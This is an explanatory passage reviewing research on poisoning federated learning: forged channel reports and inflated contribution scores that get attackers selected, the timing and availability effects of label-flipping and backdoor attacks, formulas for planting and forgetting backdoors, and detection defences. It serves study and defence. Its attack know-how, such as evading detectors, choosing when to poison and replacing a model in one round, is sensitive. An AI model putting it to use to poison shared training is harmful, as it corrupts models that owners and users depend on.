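Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning Revisited*, show every step from forging a signal to poisoning the model. Their attack, AirTrojan, targets wireless systems in which a base station with several antennas serves many clients at once. The server tries to select clients that together transmit quickly and interfere little with one another, using channel reports that describe how the signal changes between a client and each antenna. Clients send these reports themselves, unencrypted, so an attacker can read everyone else's and falsify its own.

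Lyu and colleagues test two strategies. In targeted denial of service, the attacker makes its own channel look better than a particular honest client's, so the server chooses the attacker instead. In collusion, the attacker sends a false report that makes some leading clients look worse, which raises the ranking of an accomplice that reports honestly.

In 10,000 simulated selections with 100 clients, denial of service kept the victim out every time, even when the attacker originally ranked last. Collusion worked less often the lower the accomplice originally ranked. With ten places available, it almost always worked for an accomplice ranked about 20th, but succeeded in 80% of cases for one ranked 40th, 64% for one ranked 60th and 11% for one ranked 80th.

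The researchers then combined AirTrojan with several poisoning attacks and compared four situations. The table shows results for a backdoor on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and for an untargeted attack on handwritten digits (MNIST).

| Situation | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Digit accuracy, plain averaging | Digit accuracy, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker takes part in every round | 86.1% | 10.1% | 96.4% |
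| Server selects by channel, two attackers among 100 clients | 9.9% | 91.6% | 96.4% |
| The same, with denial of service | 85.9% | 14.6% | 95.9% |
| The same, with collusion | 86.1% | 15.1% | 96.5% |

A third kind of attack, which hides a backdoor in updates made to resemble honest ones, followed the same pattern. Its success rate fell below 10% under channel-based selection, then returned to about the level reached when the attacker is guaranteed to be selected once the attacker manipulated the selection.

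The fall is unsurprising, since a server that drew ten of the 100 clients at random would include at least one of the two attackers in only about 19% of rounds. The recovery matters more because it suggests that forged reports can give attackers who control 2% of clients the near-constant participation that many attack papers assume.

The median, a robust aggregation rule, stopped the untargeted attack in every situation, so extra places did not help the attackers there. But the backdoor in the table succeeded about 85% of the time on the photographs against all seven aggregation rules tested, including the median.

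These results come from simulations with randomly generated channels and similar data on every client. They also cover only one type of selection, which Google's 2019 phone system, for example, did not use. Lyu and colleagues expect other scores to have similar weaknesses but did not test any.

Two suggested countermeasures are encrypting the channel reports, which adds some delay, and checking the reports for consistency. Both attack strategies require the attacker to know the other clients' channels, which encryption would hide, but a client could still exaggerate the quality of its own channel.

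### Inflated contributions

A server can calculate clients' scores from their updates instead of asking clients for them. Contribution evaluation does this, usually to divide money or other rewards among the organisations that train a model together. Some methods compare the model's performance with and without a client's update, some test the client's own model on data the server holds, and others measure how closely the update's direction matches the average of all updates.

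In *ACE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) deceived five such methods. Their malicious client uses recent versions of the shared model to predict its next change, and sends that prediction instead of training on its own poor data. The prediction looks like a valuable update because it resembles what the whole group is about to produce. Making it takes 7 to 271 times less computation than honest training, so the client can also finish early.

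In most of the experiments, ten clients trained for 60 rounds, and the client with the lowest contribution was the malicious one. In one test on images from 200 classes, the attack moved the malicious client from last place to second, while three simpler tricks left it last. The attack reduced the final model's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, and in some settings accuracy increased.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether five existing detection methods could identify the malicious updates. Random guessing was right 10% of the time, as expected with ten clients, but none of the five methods was right more than 2.2% of the time. Most of them flag updates that differ unusually from the rest, and one flags clients that are suspiciously similar to each other, but ACE produces neither pattern. Krum, an aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, also favours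 updates that resemble the others, and *Bypassing Krum* (2026) develops backdoor attacks that target this selection rule.

Xu and colleagues showed that an attacker can raise its contribution score and rank, and their attacker wanted a larger reward. The attack would get a client selected more often only if the server also selected by contribution rather than at random. If the server chose the five highest-ranked of ten clients, moving from tenth to second would take the attacker from no rounds to every round. A high score can also increase a client's influence without more frequent selection, since some researchers use contribution scores to give helpful clients more weight in the average, as *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes.

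ACE's updates score well because they help training, which a strongly poisoned update generally would not do. An attacker who wants to poison the model would therefore have to build a good record with helpful updates, then exploit it by sending harmful ones.

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, attacked two methods that measure how much the model improves when a client joins. Five clients trained on census data, and one of them shaped its update to raise its own score. When all five had similar data, the attacker's score in the third round roughly tripled on average under one method and doubled under the other. To do this, the attacker needed every other client's update and the server's entire test set. Its updates also improved the shared model, and Pejo and colleagues question whether this counts as an attack.

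They also tried to lower a competitor's score. This worked best when clients' data differed, but the attacker's own score fell even further than the victim's, so the method would backfire on an attacker trying to get itself selected. It might help an accomplice, because the scores of uninvolved clients often rose under one of the two scoring methods. Repeating the attack over many rounds damaged the model enough that a server monitoring performance would notice.

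Even without manipulation, contribution scores are a poor guide to which clients are honest. In another experiment by Pejo and colleagues, one of five clients flipped its labels. A score based on the direction of updates always ranked it last, but a score based on improvements to the model gave it 0.192, compared with 0.191 to 0.222 for the honest clients. When the server switched to a robust aggregation rule called Zeno, the label-flipping client scored slightly higher than all the others, although the differences were well within the variation between runs. Zeno had weakened the bad update so much that it no longer appeared harmful.

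Secure aggregation can leave clients to score themselves. The simplest contribution score compares the model with and without one client's update, but the server sees only the sum of the updates, so only the client that sent an update can subtract it. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that each client then calculates and reports its own score, which selfish clients can falsify. Systems without a central server have a similar problem. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) tests its scoring method against clients that add a fixed amount to their own score in every round and against groups of clients that inflate one another's scores.

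## What the 2020 experiment on availability and timing found

Being selected more often may help an attacker more at some stages of training than at others. In 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues varied which rounds malicious clients took part in and how often the server selected them. They concluded that attackers do the most harm when their clients are highly available in later rounds. Their evidence is stronger for timing than for availability, mainly because they tested only extreme levels of availability.

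### Fifty clients and five places per round

The researchers simulated 50 clients, and the server chose five of them in each of 200 rounds. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, also in ten classes. They divided the training pictures evenly and at random, so each client held 1,000 photographs or 1,200 clothing pictures with a similar mix of classes. Each selected client made one pass through its data, and the server took a plain average of the five resulting models.

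By default, five of the 50 clients (10%) were malicious, and they flipped the label of every example in the source class. Tolpegin and colleagues tested three flips on each dataset, choosing pairs of classes that an unpoisoned model confuses to different degrees. On CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test pictures per class, an unpoisoned model mistook 16 aeroplanes for birds, 56 cars for trucks and 200 dogs for cats.

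In the first tests, malicious clients poisoned throughout training and had no advantage in selection. When 10% of clients relabelled dogs as cats, recall for dogs fell by 7.9 percentage points from about 69%. With 20% of clients malicious it fell by 25.4 points, and with 40% it fell to zero. Even then, overall accuracy dropped only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

These averages are less precise than they look. When 10% of clients relabelled aeroplanes as birds, the average loss over ten runs was 10.2 points in one of the paper's tables and 6.3 in another, apparently for the same settings.

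### Poisoning before and after round 75

To study timing, Tolpegin and colleagues split training at round 75, by which point accuracy was improving more slowly. In one set of runs, malicious clients took part only before that round. Source-class recall fell during the attack but recovered soon after it stopped, and the finished models had roughly the same recall as unpoisoned ones. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed an extra 50 to 100 rounds to catch up.

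In the other set, malicious clients took part only from round 75 onwards. Recall then dropped sharply after a round with many malicious clients and quickly returned to normal when the next cohort had fewer. The quality of the finished model therefore depended heavily on which clients the server happened to choose at the end. The table compares final source-class recall between models whose last cohort included at least one malicious client and models whose last cohort was entirely honest.

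| Dataset | Flip | Malicious client in last round | Honest last round | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | aeroplane to bird | 73.90% | 82.45% | 8.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | car to truck | 77.30% | 89.40% | 12.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | dog to cat | 57.50% | 73.10% | 15.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST | trousers to dress | 84.32% | 96.25% | 11.93 |
| Fashion-MNIST | coat to shirt | 51.50% | 89.60% | 38.10 |
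| Fashion-MNIST | shirt to T-shirt | 49.80% | 73.15% | 23.35 |

The average difference is 12.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.46 points on Fashion-MNIST. The models with an honest last round had also been under attack since round 75, yet their recall for dogs was no lower than the unpoisoned model's in the earlier test. One honest round, or a short run of them, seems to have undone most of the damage.

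If the server chooses uniformly, the chance that at least one of the five malicious clients is in the last cohort is

$$1 - \binom{45}{5}\bigg/\binom{50}{5} \approx 42\%.$$

An attacker who relied on luck would therefore usually fail. Multiplying the average differences by this chance gives an expected loss of about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on Fashion-MNIST, but a single released model would usually lose either much more or almost nothing.

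The comparison is fairly convincing because the server selected clients at random, so the runs that ended with a malicious client should otherwise be like those that didn't. But the groups may be small. If Tolpegin and colleagues sorted the ten runs of each setting by their last cohort, only about four would have ended with a malicious client.

The experiment's comparison of early and late attacks is harder to interpret. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, summarise it as showing that late poison is significantly more effective than early poison. That is true of the finished models, but the late attack could last 126 rounds, nearly two-thirds of all training, while the early one could last only 74. The experiment also does not show what an attack confined to the last ten or 20 rounds would do.

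### Raising the attacker's share of the places

Tolpegin and colleagues then gave the malicious clients an advantage in selection, set by a parameter $\alpha$. They describe $\alpha$ as the availability of malicious clients, but it is the probability that any given place in the cohort goes to one of them. This makes it their effective share of the cohort, up to the limit set by the number of malicious clients. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and five malicious clients, the attacker fills three of the five places on average and has a 99% chance of at least one place in the last round, compared with 42% under uniform selection.

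The 2020 experiment tested attacker availability ($\alpha$) at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with poisoning from round 75 onwards. The result for each value was source-class recall, averaged over the last 125 rounds and over three runs. When the attacker controlled at least 10% of the clients, recall fell further with each increase in $\alpha$ on both datasets, and some losses exceeded 20 points.

The table shows the availability ratio that the default attacker, who controls five of the 50 clients, needs to reach each value of $\alpha$. Each ratio comes from setting the effective share equal to $\alpha$ in the earlier formula, with the attacker's clients always online.

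| $\alpha$ | Availability ratio | Honest availability | Honest clients online, of 45 | Malicious clients in a cohort of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13.5 | 7.4% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 4.8% | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 2.8% | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 1.2% | 0.6 | 4.5 |

Honest clients are rarely as scarce as the experiment assumed. The phone traces that Garg and colleagues compared had mean availabilities of about 15% to 50%, which would give an attacker with 10% of clients an $\alpha$ between 0.18 and 0.43, below all four tested values. At $\alpha = 0.9$, fewer than one honest client would be online on average, and a server would probably postpone the round.

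In a figure caption, Tolpegin and colleagues nevertheless describe $\alpha = 0.6$ as "close to" the availability of honest clients. This would be fair if half of all clients were malicious, because they would then be 1.5 times as available as honest ones. With 10% of clients malicious, equal availability corresponds to $\alpha = 0.1$. The tested range is more plausible for attackers who control more clients. An attacker with 20% of clients needs them to be six times as available as honest ones to reach $\alpha = 0.6$, which is possible if honest phones are online about a sixth of the time.

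A smaller advantage would still make a last-round place likely. If all five malicious clients and 11 of the 45 honest ones are online, a ratio of about 4, the attacker has at least one place in the last round 89% of the time. It fills only one or two places on average, though, so its effect on the model would probably be smaller than in the tests with $\alpha$ of 0.6 or more.

### The missing baseline

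The availability test has no runs in which malicious and honest clients are equally available. Recall falls as $\alpha$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but without that baseline we can't tell how much of the total loss comes from the attacker's advantage in selection and how much the attacker would have caused anyway.

In the earlier runs, which gave malicious clients no availability advantage, the model lost between 6 and 10 points on CIFAR-10 when 10% of clients were malicious. A loss of more than 20 points would be at least twice as large, but the comparison is rough because the earlier attack ran from the first round and the researchers measured only the finished model. The losses above 20 points also come from a set of tests that includes malicious shares above 10%. At a share of 20%, relabelling dogs as cats caused a loss of 25.4 points even without a boost to availability.

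Small differences between neighbouring values of $\alpha$ are less certain because the experiment used three runs instead of the usual ten. Averaging over 125 rounds removes much of the round-to-round variation, but not differences between runs, such as which clients were malicious and how the pictures were divided among the clients. The average also describes the model during the attack, whereas users receive only the final version.

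For attackers with less than 10% of the clients, changing $\alpha$ made little difference. Tolpegin and colleagues explain that such an attacker has too few clients to fill more places. For example, an attacker with 4% of the clients has only two, and both are already in the cohort in 91% of rounds at $\alpha = 0.6$ and in nearly every round at $\alpha = 0.9$. The test therefore compares attackers that are all close to their maximum participation.

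At $\alpha = 0.6$, those two clients fill an average of 1.9 places per round, more than nine times the 0.2 they would fill at equal availability. The experiment has no runs at equal availability, so it does not measure the effect of this increase and cannot show that availability hardly matters to small attackers.

### Swings from one round to the next

Comparing consecutive rounds gives better evidence that extra places for malicious clients matter. From round 75 onwards, Tolpegin and colleagues recorded how the number of malicious clients selected and the source-class recall changed from each round to the next. Recall fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when a cohort had three or four more malicious clients than the previous one, and rose by similar amounts when it had three or four fewer.

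Each round serves as the baseline for the next, so this comparison doesn't need a separate one. It also explains the jagged recall curves, because the number of malicious clients varies by chance even when $\alpha$ is fixed. But the largest changes in that number are rare. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a rise of exactly four malicious clients should occur about once in 116 rounds, or roughly once per run, so the most extreme averages may be based on few observations.

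Swings of this size also depend on the small cohort. Each client supplies a fifth of the average, so a change of three or four clients replaces 60% or 80% of it. In a cohort of several hundred phones, the attacker's share would hardly ever change that much by chance, but an attacker who controlled enough phones could cause such a change deliberately by switching them all to poisoning at once.

### Follow-up experiments

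*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on CIFAR-10. With 10% of clients compromised and the same four values of $\alpha$, attackers poisoned either the first 120 or the last 60 of 200 rounds. Clean training corrected the early attack, while the late attack did more damage to the attacked class in the final model. The late attack was half as long, so its greater effect cannot be due to length. This removes the main ambiguity in the 2020 comparison, at least for attackers who dominate the cohort.

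The two studies differ on how quickly the model recovers. In the 2020 experiment, recall often returned to normal as soon as a cohort contained fewer malicious clients, but Wei, Huang and colleagues found that poison could remain effective for 30 to 50 rounds. This may be because they used high values of $\alpha$, which put malicious clients in almost every round of the attack. Under uniform selection, more than half of the rounds would have no malicious clients, so the model would have frequent chances to recover.

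In *Visualizing the Shadows*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a demonstration tool on the published code from 2020. It uses the same 50 clients, five places and 200 rounds, and lets users change when the attack starts and the value of $\alpha$. In their experiments, attacks that started around round 70 did the most damage, and very late ones had too little time to take effect. Wei, Huang and colleagues also found that attacks were weak if they started too late. Zhang and colleagues do not compare results across values of $\alpha$.

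Neither follow-up includes a baseline at equal availability, and neither is independent of the original work. Ling Liu is an author of the 2020 paper and of the follow-up by Wei, Huang and colleagues, and Wenqi Wei is an author of both follow-ups. Wei and Liu also worked on *Demystifying Data Poisoning Attacks in Distributed Learning as a Service* (Wei, Chow and colleagues, 2024), which examines what starting time makes an attack most harmful. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with different levels of availability.

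### Finding the malicious updates

Tolpegin and colleagues also proposed a defence. It relies on the fact that clients who label dogs as cats push the part of the model that recognises dogs in a different direction from clients who label them correctly. The server looks for this difference in four steps:

1. It subtracts the shared model from each client's model to obtain that client's update.
2. It keeps only the parameters connected to the output for the suspected source class. In the CIFAR-10 network, this leaves 128 weights per class.
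3. It collects these values from many clients and rounds, and rescales them so that each parameter has the same mean and spread.
4. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and plots each update as a point along the first two.

If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it repeats the procedure for each class. It needs no test data of its own.

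Tolpegin and colleagues plotted the updates from all rounds after the tenth and found that malicious and honest ones formed separate clusters. The clusters were separate on both datasets, with between 2% and 20% of clients malicious. Dividing the data evenly probably helped, because it made honest updates resemble one another. The researchers left uneven data for later work, along with attackers who relabel only some of their source-class examples to avoid detection.

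Separating honest and malicious updates is less reliable in a single round. Zhang and colleagues found no clear separation when five of 50 clients were malicious and the poisoning came early in training, and the clusters merged when 30 of the 50 were malicious. Their plots of these failures each show one round, whereas the successful plots from 2020 combine 190 rounds. A server that waits to collect many rounds of malicious updates may therefore not detect a late attack before training ends. *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out that defences of this kind depend on honest and malicious updates being separable.

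When poisoned updates separate from honest ones, removing the outliers can be effective. In one CIFAR-10 test by Wei, Huang and colleagues, 10% of clients relabelled pictures as trucks. The attacked class's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 88.1% to 50.3%. Adding random noise to the updates raised it to 78.7%, and combining the noise with removal of outliers found by principal component analysis raised it to 87.1%.

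A server that finds two clusters of updates still has to determine which one is malicious. The smaller one isn't necessarily malicious, because with $\alpha = 0.6$ the attacker sends 60% of the updates during the attack. If the server can recognise returning clients, it may detect that the larger cluster comes from only five of them. Excluding those clients from later rounds, as Tolpegin and colleagues suggest, also requires recognising them, which is difficult when phones take part anonymously.

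The method cannot work under secure aggregation in its usual form, because the server sees only the sum of the updates and has no individual updates to separate. An operator who wants this defence must therefore let the server inspect each client's update and give up the privacy that secure aggregation offers.

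## When in training an attack does most harm

In the 2020 experiment, label flipping that stopped at round 75 had almost no lasting effect, while the effects of poisoning that continued to the end often remained in the finished model. Some untargeted attacks, however, are most effective in the first rounds. Some recent backdoors last through more than a thousand rounds of honest training, so an attacker can plant them long before release.

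### How honest updates overwrite poison

A poisoned update changes the model's parameters, and the next cohort starts training from the changed values. If the honest clients' data conflict with the poison, training on those data moves the parameters back.

A model with a single parameter shows how quickly this can happen. Let $d_t$ be the parameter's distance in round $t$ from the value that honest data favour. The attacker's data favour a value at distance $D$, and its clients fill a share $p$ of the places. In each round, every client closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between the current value and the one its own data favour. Averaging the updates gives

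$$d_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,d_t + \eta\,p\,D.$$

If the parameter starts at the honest value, then $n$ rounds of attack followed by $k$ honest rounds leave it at a distance of

$$p\,D\,\bigl[1-(1-\eta)^n\bigr](1-\eta)^k.$$

Suppose the attacker fills 31% of the places for ten rounds.

| Gap closed per round | Damage if the model is released at once | Damage after ten honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% of $D$ | 3% of $D$ |
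| 2% | 5.7% of $D$ | 4.6% of $D$ |

Ten honest rounds undo almost nine-tenths of the damage at the higher rate and less than a fifth at the lower rate. In both cases the attack does the most harm if no honest rounds follow it, because users receive only the released model.

The fraction $\eta$ depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers often lower the learning rate during training. This slows poisoning and repair equally if malicious clients run the normal software, as in label flipping. But an attacker who alters updates directly can ignore the learning rate and send a large update when honest clients can send only small ones.

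A backdoor weakens only because honest clients' training changes parameters that it happens to rely on. Honest data contain no triggers, so nothing in them contradicts the backdoor. Neves argues that early backdoors are fragile because honest updates change the model most at the start, and therefore starts the attack only once those updates have largely converged. In one CIFAR-10 example, it begins at round 1,800. Neves describes label flipping, however, as direct competition between honest and malicious clients, because honest clients may hold correctly labelled examples of the class under attack.

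Small honest updates also let an attacker replace the whole model in one round. Suppose a cohort has $m$ clients with equal weight, the current model is $w_t$, and the attacker wants to replace it with $x$. One malicious client can send the update $m(x-w_t)$. If the honest updates are close to zero, the average is $x-w_t$ and the next model is $x$. Earlier in training, larger honest updates would pull the result away from $x$.

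Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, compare this replacement strategy with poisoning over many rounds. They consider replacement highly effective but less realistic, because an attacker would typically need privileged access to do it undetected. Poisoning over many rounds requires no such access, but they warn that the model may gradually forget a backdoor planted by a single client.

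### A mathematical model of planting and forgetting

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, calculate how often a backdoor survives this competition. In their setting, a model's owner gives each training step to one outside trainer, who is malicious with probability $p$ and honest with probability $q = 1-p$. The attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps to plant a backdoor, which means raising its success rate above a chosen threshold. The backdoor then survives up to $\pi$ honest steps in a row, and one more pushes its success rate below the threshold.

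How long planting takes depends on what honest steps do to a half-finished backdoor. In the attacker's best case, they leave it intact. Each malicious step then takes an average of $1/p$ steps to come round, so the expected time is

$$\mu_I = \frac{\tau}{p}.$$

In the worst case, a single honest step wipes out all progress, and the attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps in a row. Let $E_i$ be the expected time to get $i$ in a row. After $i-1$ in a row, the attacker needs one more step, and with probability $q$ that step is honest and the count starts again. So $E_i = E_{i-1} + 1 + qE_i$, which gives $E_i = (E_{i-1}+1)/p$. Applying this $\tau$ times, starting from $E_0 = 0$, gives

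$$\mu_I = \frac{1-p^{\tau}}{q\,p^{\tau}}.$$

Removing the backdoor is the same problem with the roles reversed, since honest trainers need $\pi+1$ steps in a row and any malicious step restores the backdoor to full strength. The expected time for which it stays active is therefore

$$\mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}.$$

Seddik and colleagues assume that a faded backdoor is only one malicious step away from working again. The expected time to replant it, $\mu_R$, is $1/p$ if honest steps preserve progress. If they reset it, the attacker takes one step and, with probability $q$, has to start from nothing, so $\mu_R = 1 + q\mu_I = 1/p^{\tau}$. In the long run, the backdoor is active for a fraction

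$$P = \frac{\mu_A}{\mu_A+\mu_R}$$

of all steps. This is also the probability that it works if the owner stops training at a moment the attacker cannot predict.

The table uses $\tau = 5$ and $\pi = 10$. It compares an attacker who gets 10% of the steps with one who gets 31% (30.8% in the calculation). The larger figure is the effective share of an attacker who has 10% of clients and keeps them always online, while honest clients are online a quarter of the time.

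| | 10% of steps | 31% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to plant the backdoor first, progress preserved | 50 | 16 |
| Steps to plant the backdoor first, progress reset | 111,110 | 522 |
| Steps for which it stays active | 22 | 182 |
| Steps to replant it, progress preserved | 10 | 3 |
| Steps to replant it, progress reset | 100,000 | 363 |
| Long-run success, progress preserved | 69% | 98% |
| Long-run success, progress reset | 0.02% | 33% |

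The results table in the original paper lists the times for initially planting the backdoor beside success probabilities that depend on the times for replanting it. For example, with 10% of steps and progress preserved, the table lists 50 steps, but the 69% success rate that Seddik and colleagues correctly report comes from using 10 in the formula. Using 50 would give 30%.

If honest steps preserve progress, the formula for $P$ simplifies to $1-q^{\pi+1}$, the probability that at least one of the last $\pi+1$ steps was malicious. In this example, 11 honest steps at the end of training are enough to disable the backdoor, however much poisoning came before.

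An attacker that knows when training will end can delay poisoning, but not for too long. Suppose it starts 20 steps before release and honest steps preserve its progress. If it is selected for 10% of the steps, it has a 4% chance of getting the five it needs and leaving the backdoor active. If it is selected for 31%, the chance is 78%. Starting 100 steps before release raises these chances to 68% and 98%, respectively, almost the same as in the long run. More frequent selection therefore lets an attacker start later. Seddik and colleagues assume that attackers don't know when training will end, because otherwise they could poison just the final steps.

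Planting a backdoor can also be much faster than in the example. Seddik and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a three-by-three-pixel patch as the trigger. They estimated that the backdoor needed two malicious steps to reach a 50% success rate and then lasted through 27 honest ones. With these values, an attacker with 1% of the steps would have an active backdoor between 0.3% and 25% of the time, depending on whether honest steps reset or preserve the attacker's progress. If higher availability raised the attacker's share to 3.9%, the range would be 7% to 67%.

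These probabilities don't carry over directly to federated learning. Seddik and colleagues model one trainer at a time, whereas a federated server averages updates from a cohort. An attacker with 31% of the places contributes to almost every round but rarely controls one completely, so each of its updates is weaker and honest updates arrive at the same time. The calculation also keeps $\tau$ and $\pi$ constant, although a backdoor should last longer as training proceeds and honest updates shrink. A modest increase in the attacker's share can still raise its chance of success sharply in federated learning.

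In their experiment, when half of the 100 trainers were malicious and there were no audits or penalties, the backdoor faded from time to time over 10,000 steps but kept returning.

### Poisoning in the middle or at the end

In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp compare attacks of equal length at two stages of training, which the 2020 experiment did not do. They trained eight types of model on MNIST's handwritten digits for ten rounds with 50 or 100 clients, a quarter of them malicious. The malicious clients attacked either in all ten rounds, in only the middle 30% of rounds, or in only the last 30%.

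In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabelled each digit as the next one up, with nine becoming zero. The attack is untargeted because it affects every class. The table shows the finished models' accuracy for four of the eight types and the average for all eight.

| Model | No attack | All rounds | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.8% | 61.9% | 85.3% | 74.5% |
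| Convolutional network | 94.5% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 75.6% |
| LSTM network | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| Random forest | 77.7% | 72.4% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| Average of all eight | 89.8% | 83.7% | 88.2% | 82.0% |

The late attack caused an average loss of 7.8 percentage points, and the middle one 1.5. This is good evidence that honest training after an attack repairs the damage from label flipping, even when only a few rounds remain.

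Three rounds of poisoning at the end did more damage on average than ten rounds throughout training, which included the same three. This is harder to explain. A model trained on false labels from the start may settle into a compromise between the false and correct labels, while a sudden change near the end may disrupt it more. The difference could also be due to chance, since Mapakshi and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs.

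The random forest lost 7.6 points to the middle attack, far more than any other model. A likely reason is that its server keeps all the decision trees it collects from clients in every round, rather than averaging parameters. Later trees from honest clients can therefore outvote poisoned ones but never overwrite them.

Mapakshi and colleagues found that a stronger attack, MPAF, did lasting damage even in the middle of training. MPAF pushes the shared model towards a randomly initialised one. After the middle attack, three neural networks had accuracies between 9% and 18%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and they did not recover in the few honest rounds that remained. A support vector classifier recovered completely, but late attacks reduced its accuracy from 90.0% to 45.8%.

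Repair also helps a defence that misses some poison. Mapakshi and colleagues added a filter trained on labelled examples of honest and malicious clients. Against MPAF, it restored the convolutional network to 92.6% accuracy when the attack came in the middle of training, but only to 83.2% when the attack came at the end.

Mapakshi and colleagues did not test an attack confined to the first rounds. They conclude that attacks in earlier rounds have little effect, but their evidence comes from the middle of training, and the MPAF results contradict that conclusion for several models. Every client also trained in every round, so the study provides no evidence about how the timing of an attack interacts with client selection.

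### Critical periods early in training

Some damage from the first rounds may be permanent. A critical learning period is a stretch of training when poor data harms a neural network in ways that later training cannot fix. The single-parameter example above cannot show this effect, because honest training always returns the parameter to the same value. Training a neural network can end at many different sets of parameter values, and early damage could steer it towards a worse one.

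*Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to improve untargeted attacks. Most such attacks send the same number of malicious updates in every round. The paper's attack sends more during critical periods, which the attacker detects during training from round-to-round changes in the federated gradient norm. A gradient shows how to change a model's parameters to reduce its errors, and the norm is the gradient's overall size. *DeFL*, a 2023 defence from the same group, also uses gradient norms, both to find critical periods and to identify malicious clients.

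If the ordinary attack uses $m$ malicious clients per round, the adjusted one uses $2m$ in critical periods and $m/2$ at other times. With critical periods making up a fraction $c$ of the rounds, the average is

$$2mc + \frac{m}{2}(1-c) = m\,(0.5+1.5c).$$

The attacker therefore saves effort if critical periods cover less than a third of training. If $m$ is 8 and the first fifth of the rounds is critical, the attacker uses 16 clients in those rounds and 4 afterwards, for an average of 6.4 per round.

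Yan and colleagues report that this change made existing attacks up to 6.85 times as damaging. The gain is smaller for an attacker who already uses the best available method. The table compares the strongest attack of each kind when the server combines updates with a trimmed mean and the attacker cannot see honest updates.

| Data and network | Accuracy lost, fixed number of clients | Accuracy lost, adjusted number |
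|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 10.3 points | 22.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 13.1 | 21.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, AlexNet | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| MNIST, small network | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Shakespeare's plays, LSTM | 9.0 | 12.2 |

Across all the datasets and the five robust aggregation rules tested, the adjusted attack did between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much damage as the fixed one. GraSP, a simpler attack from the same paper that controls the angle between the poisoned and honest averages, also did more damage when adjusted. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and the Multi-Krum aggregation rule, GraSP's damage rose from 13.8 to 28.6 points.

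Part of the gain may come from concentrating malicious clients rather than from doing so early. Robust aggregation can often absorb a few bad updates but fails when there are many. Yan and colleagues cite tests in which raising the malicious share from 10% to 25% made attacks 2.7 to 4.2 times as damaging, which exceeds the 2.5-fold increase in malicious clients. The attack also continues throughout training, with $m/2$ malicious clients active to the end. The results in the table therefore show that extra effort in early rounds is worthwhile for an untargeted attacker, but they do not show that the model would fail to recover if the attacker then left.

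An attacker can double the number of malicious clients only if the server selects enough of them. Yan and colleagues calculate that if the server selects 32 of 128 clients uniformly, an attacker must control 42 of the clients to get at least eight of the 32 places in nine out of ten rounds. If the attacker's clients are always online and honest clients are online a quarter of the time, 12 are enough. High availability can therefore be as useful to an attacker in the first rounds as in the last.

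*Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning* (2025) also found, in a much smaller experiment with two attackers among six clients on CIFAR-10, that the attack had more effect early in training than after the model had learned useful features. However, the early attack also exceeded the level at which a defence would probably detect it.

Untargeted attackers may also waste some later rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2025) observe in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that existing attacks coordinate malicious clients within a round but not across rounds. The clients may push the model one way in one round and another way later, so the effects partly cancel. An attack that always pushes in the same direction can gain more from a long run of rounds.

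### The best round to start a backdoor

A backdoor attacker who plans to continue until the model is released must choose when to start. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested starting points from round 1 to round 450 of a 500-round run on CIFAR-10. Thirty of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server chose ten clients per round. Starting at round 100 gave a notably high success rate, although the model did not converge until about round 200. Later starts worked less well, which they attribute to too little training on poisoned data.

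This is evidence against waiting too long, but it does not show that early poison survives, because poisoning continued to the end of every run and left no time for the model to recover. Attacks that started earlier also sent far more poisoned updates. With an average of three malicious clients per round, an attack from round 100 sends about 1,200, compared with 150 for an attack from round 450.

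The type of trigger makes the comparison harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues used faint patterns that covered the whole image and were designed to exploit the shared model as it stood when the attack began. The starting round therefore affected the trigger's design as well as the time available for poisoning. The patterns worked on 77.4% of inputs even when the model had never trained on them, compared with 88.8% after poisoning, so most of their success came from the design.

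Starting the attack later than round 100 also had an advantage, because later starts left the finished model more accurate on ordinary images, and a drop in accuracy could alert the server. Hao and colleagues chose round 200 for their main experiments as a compromise.

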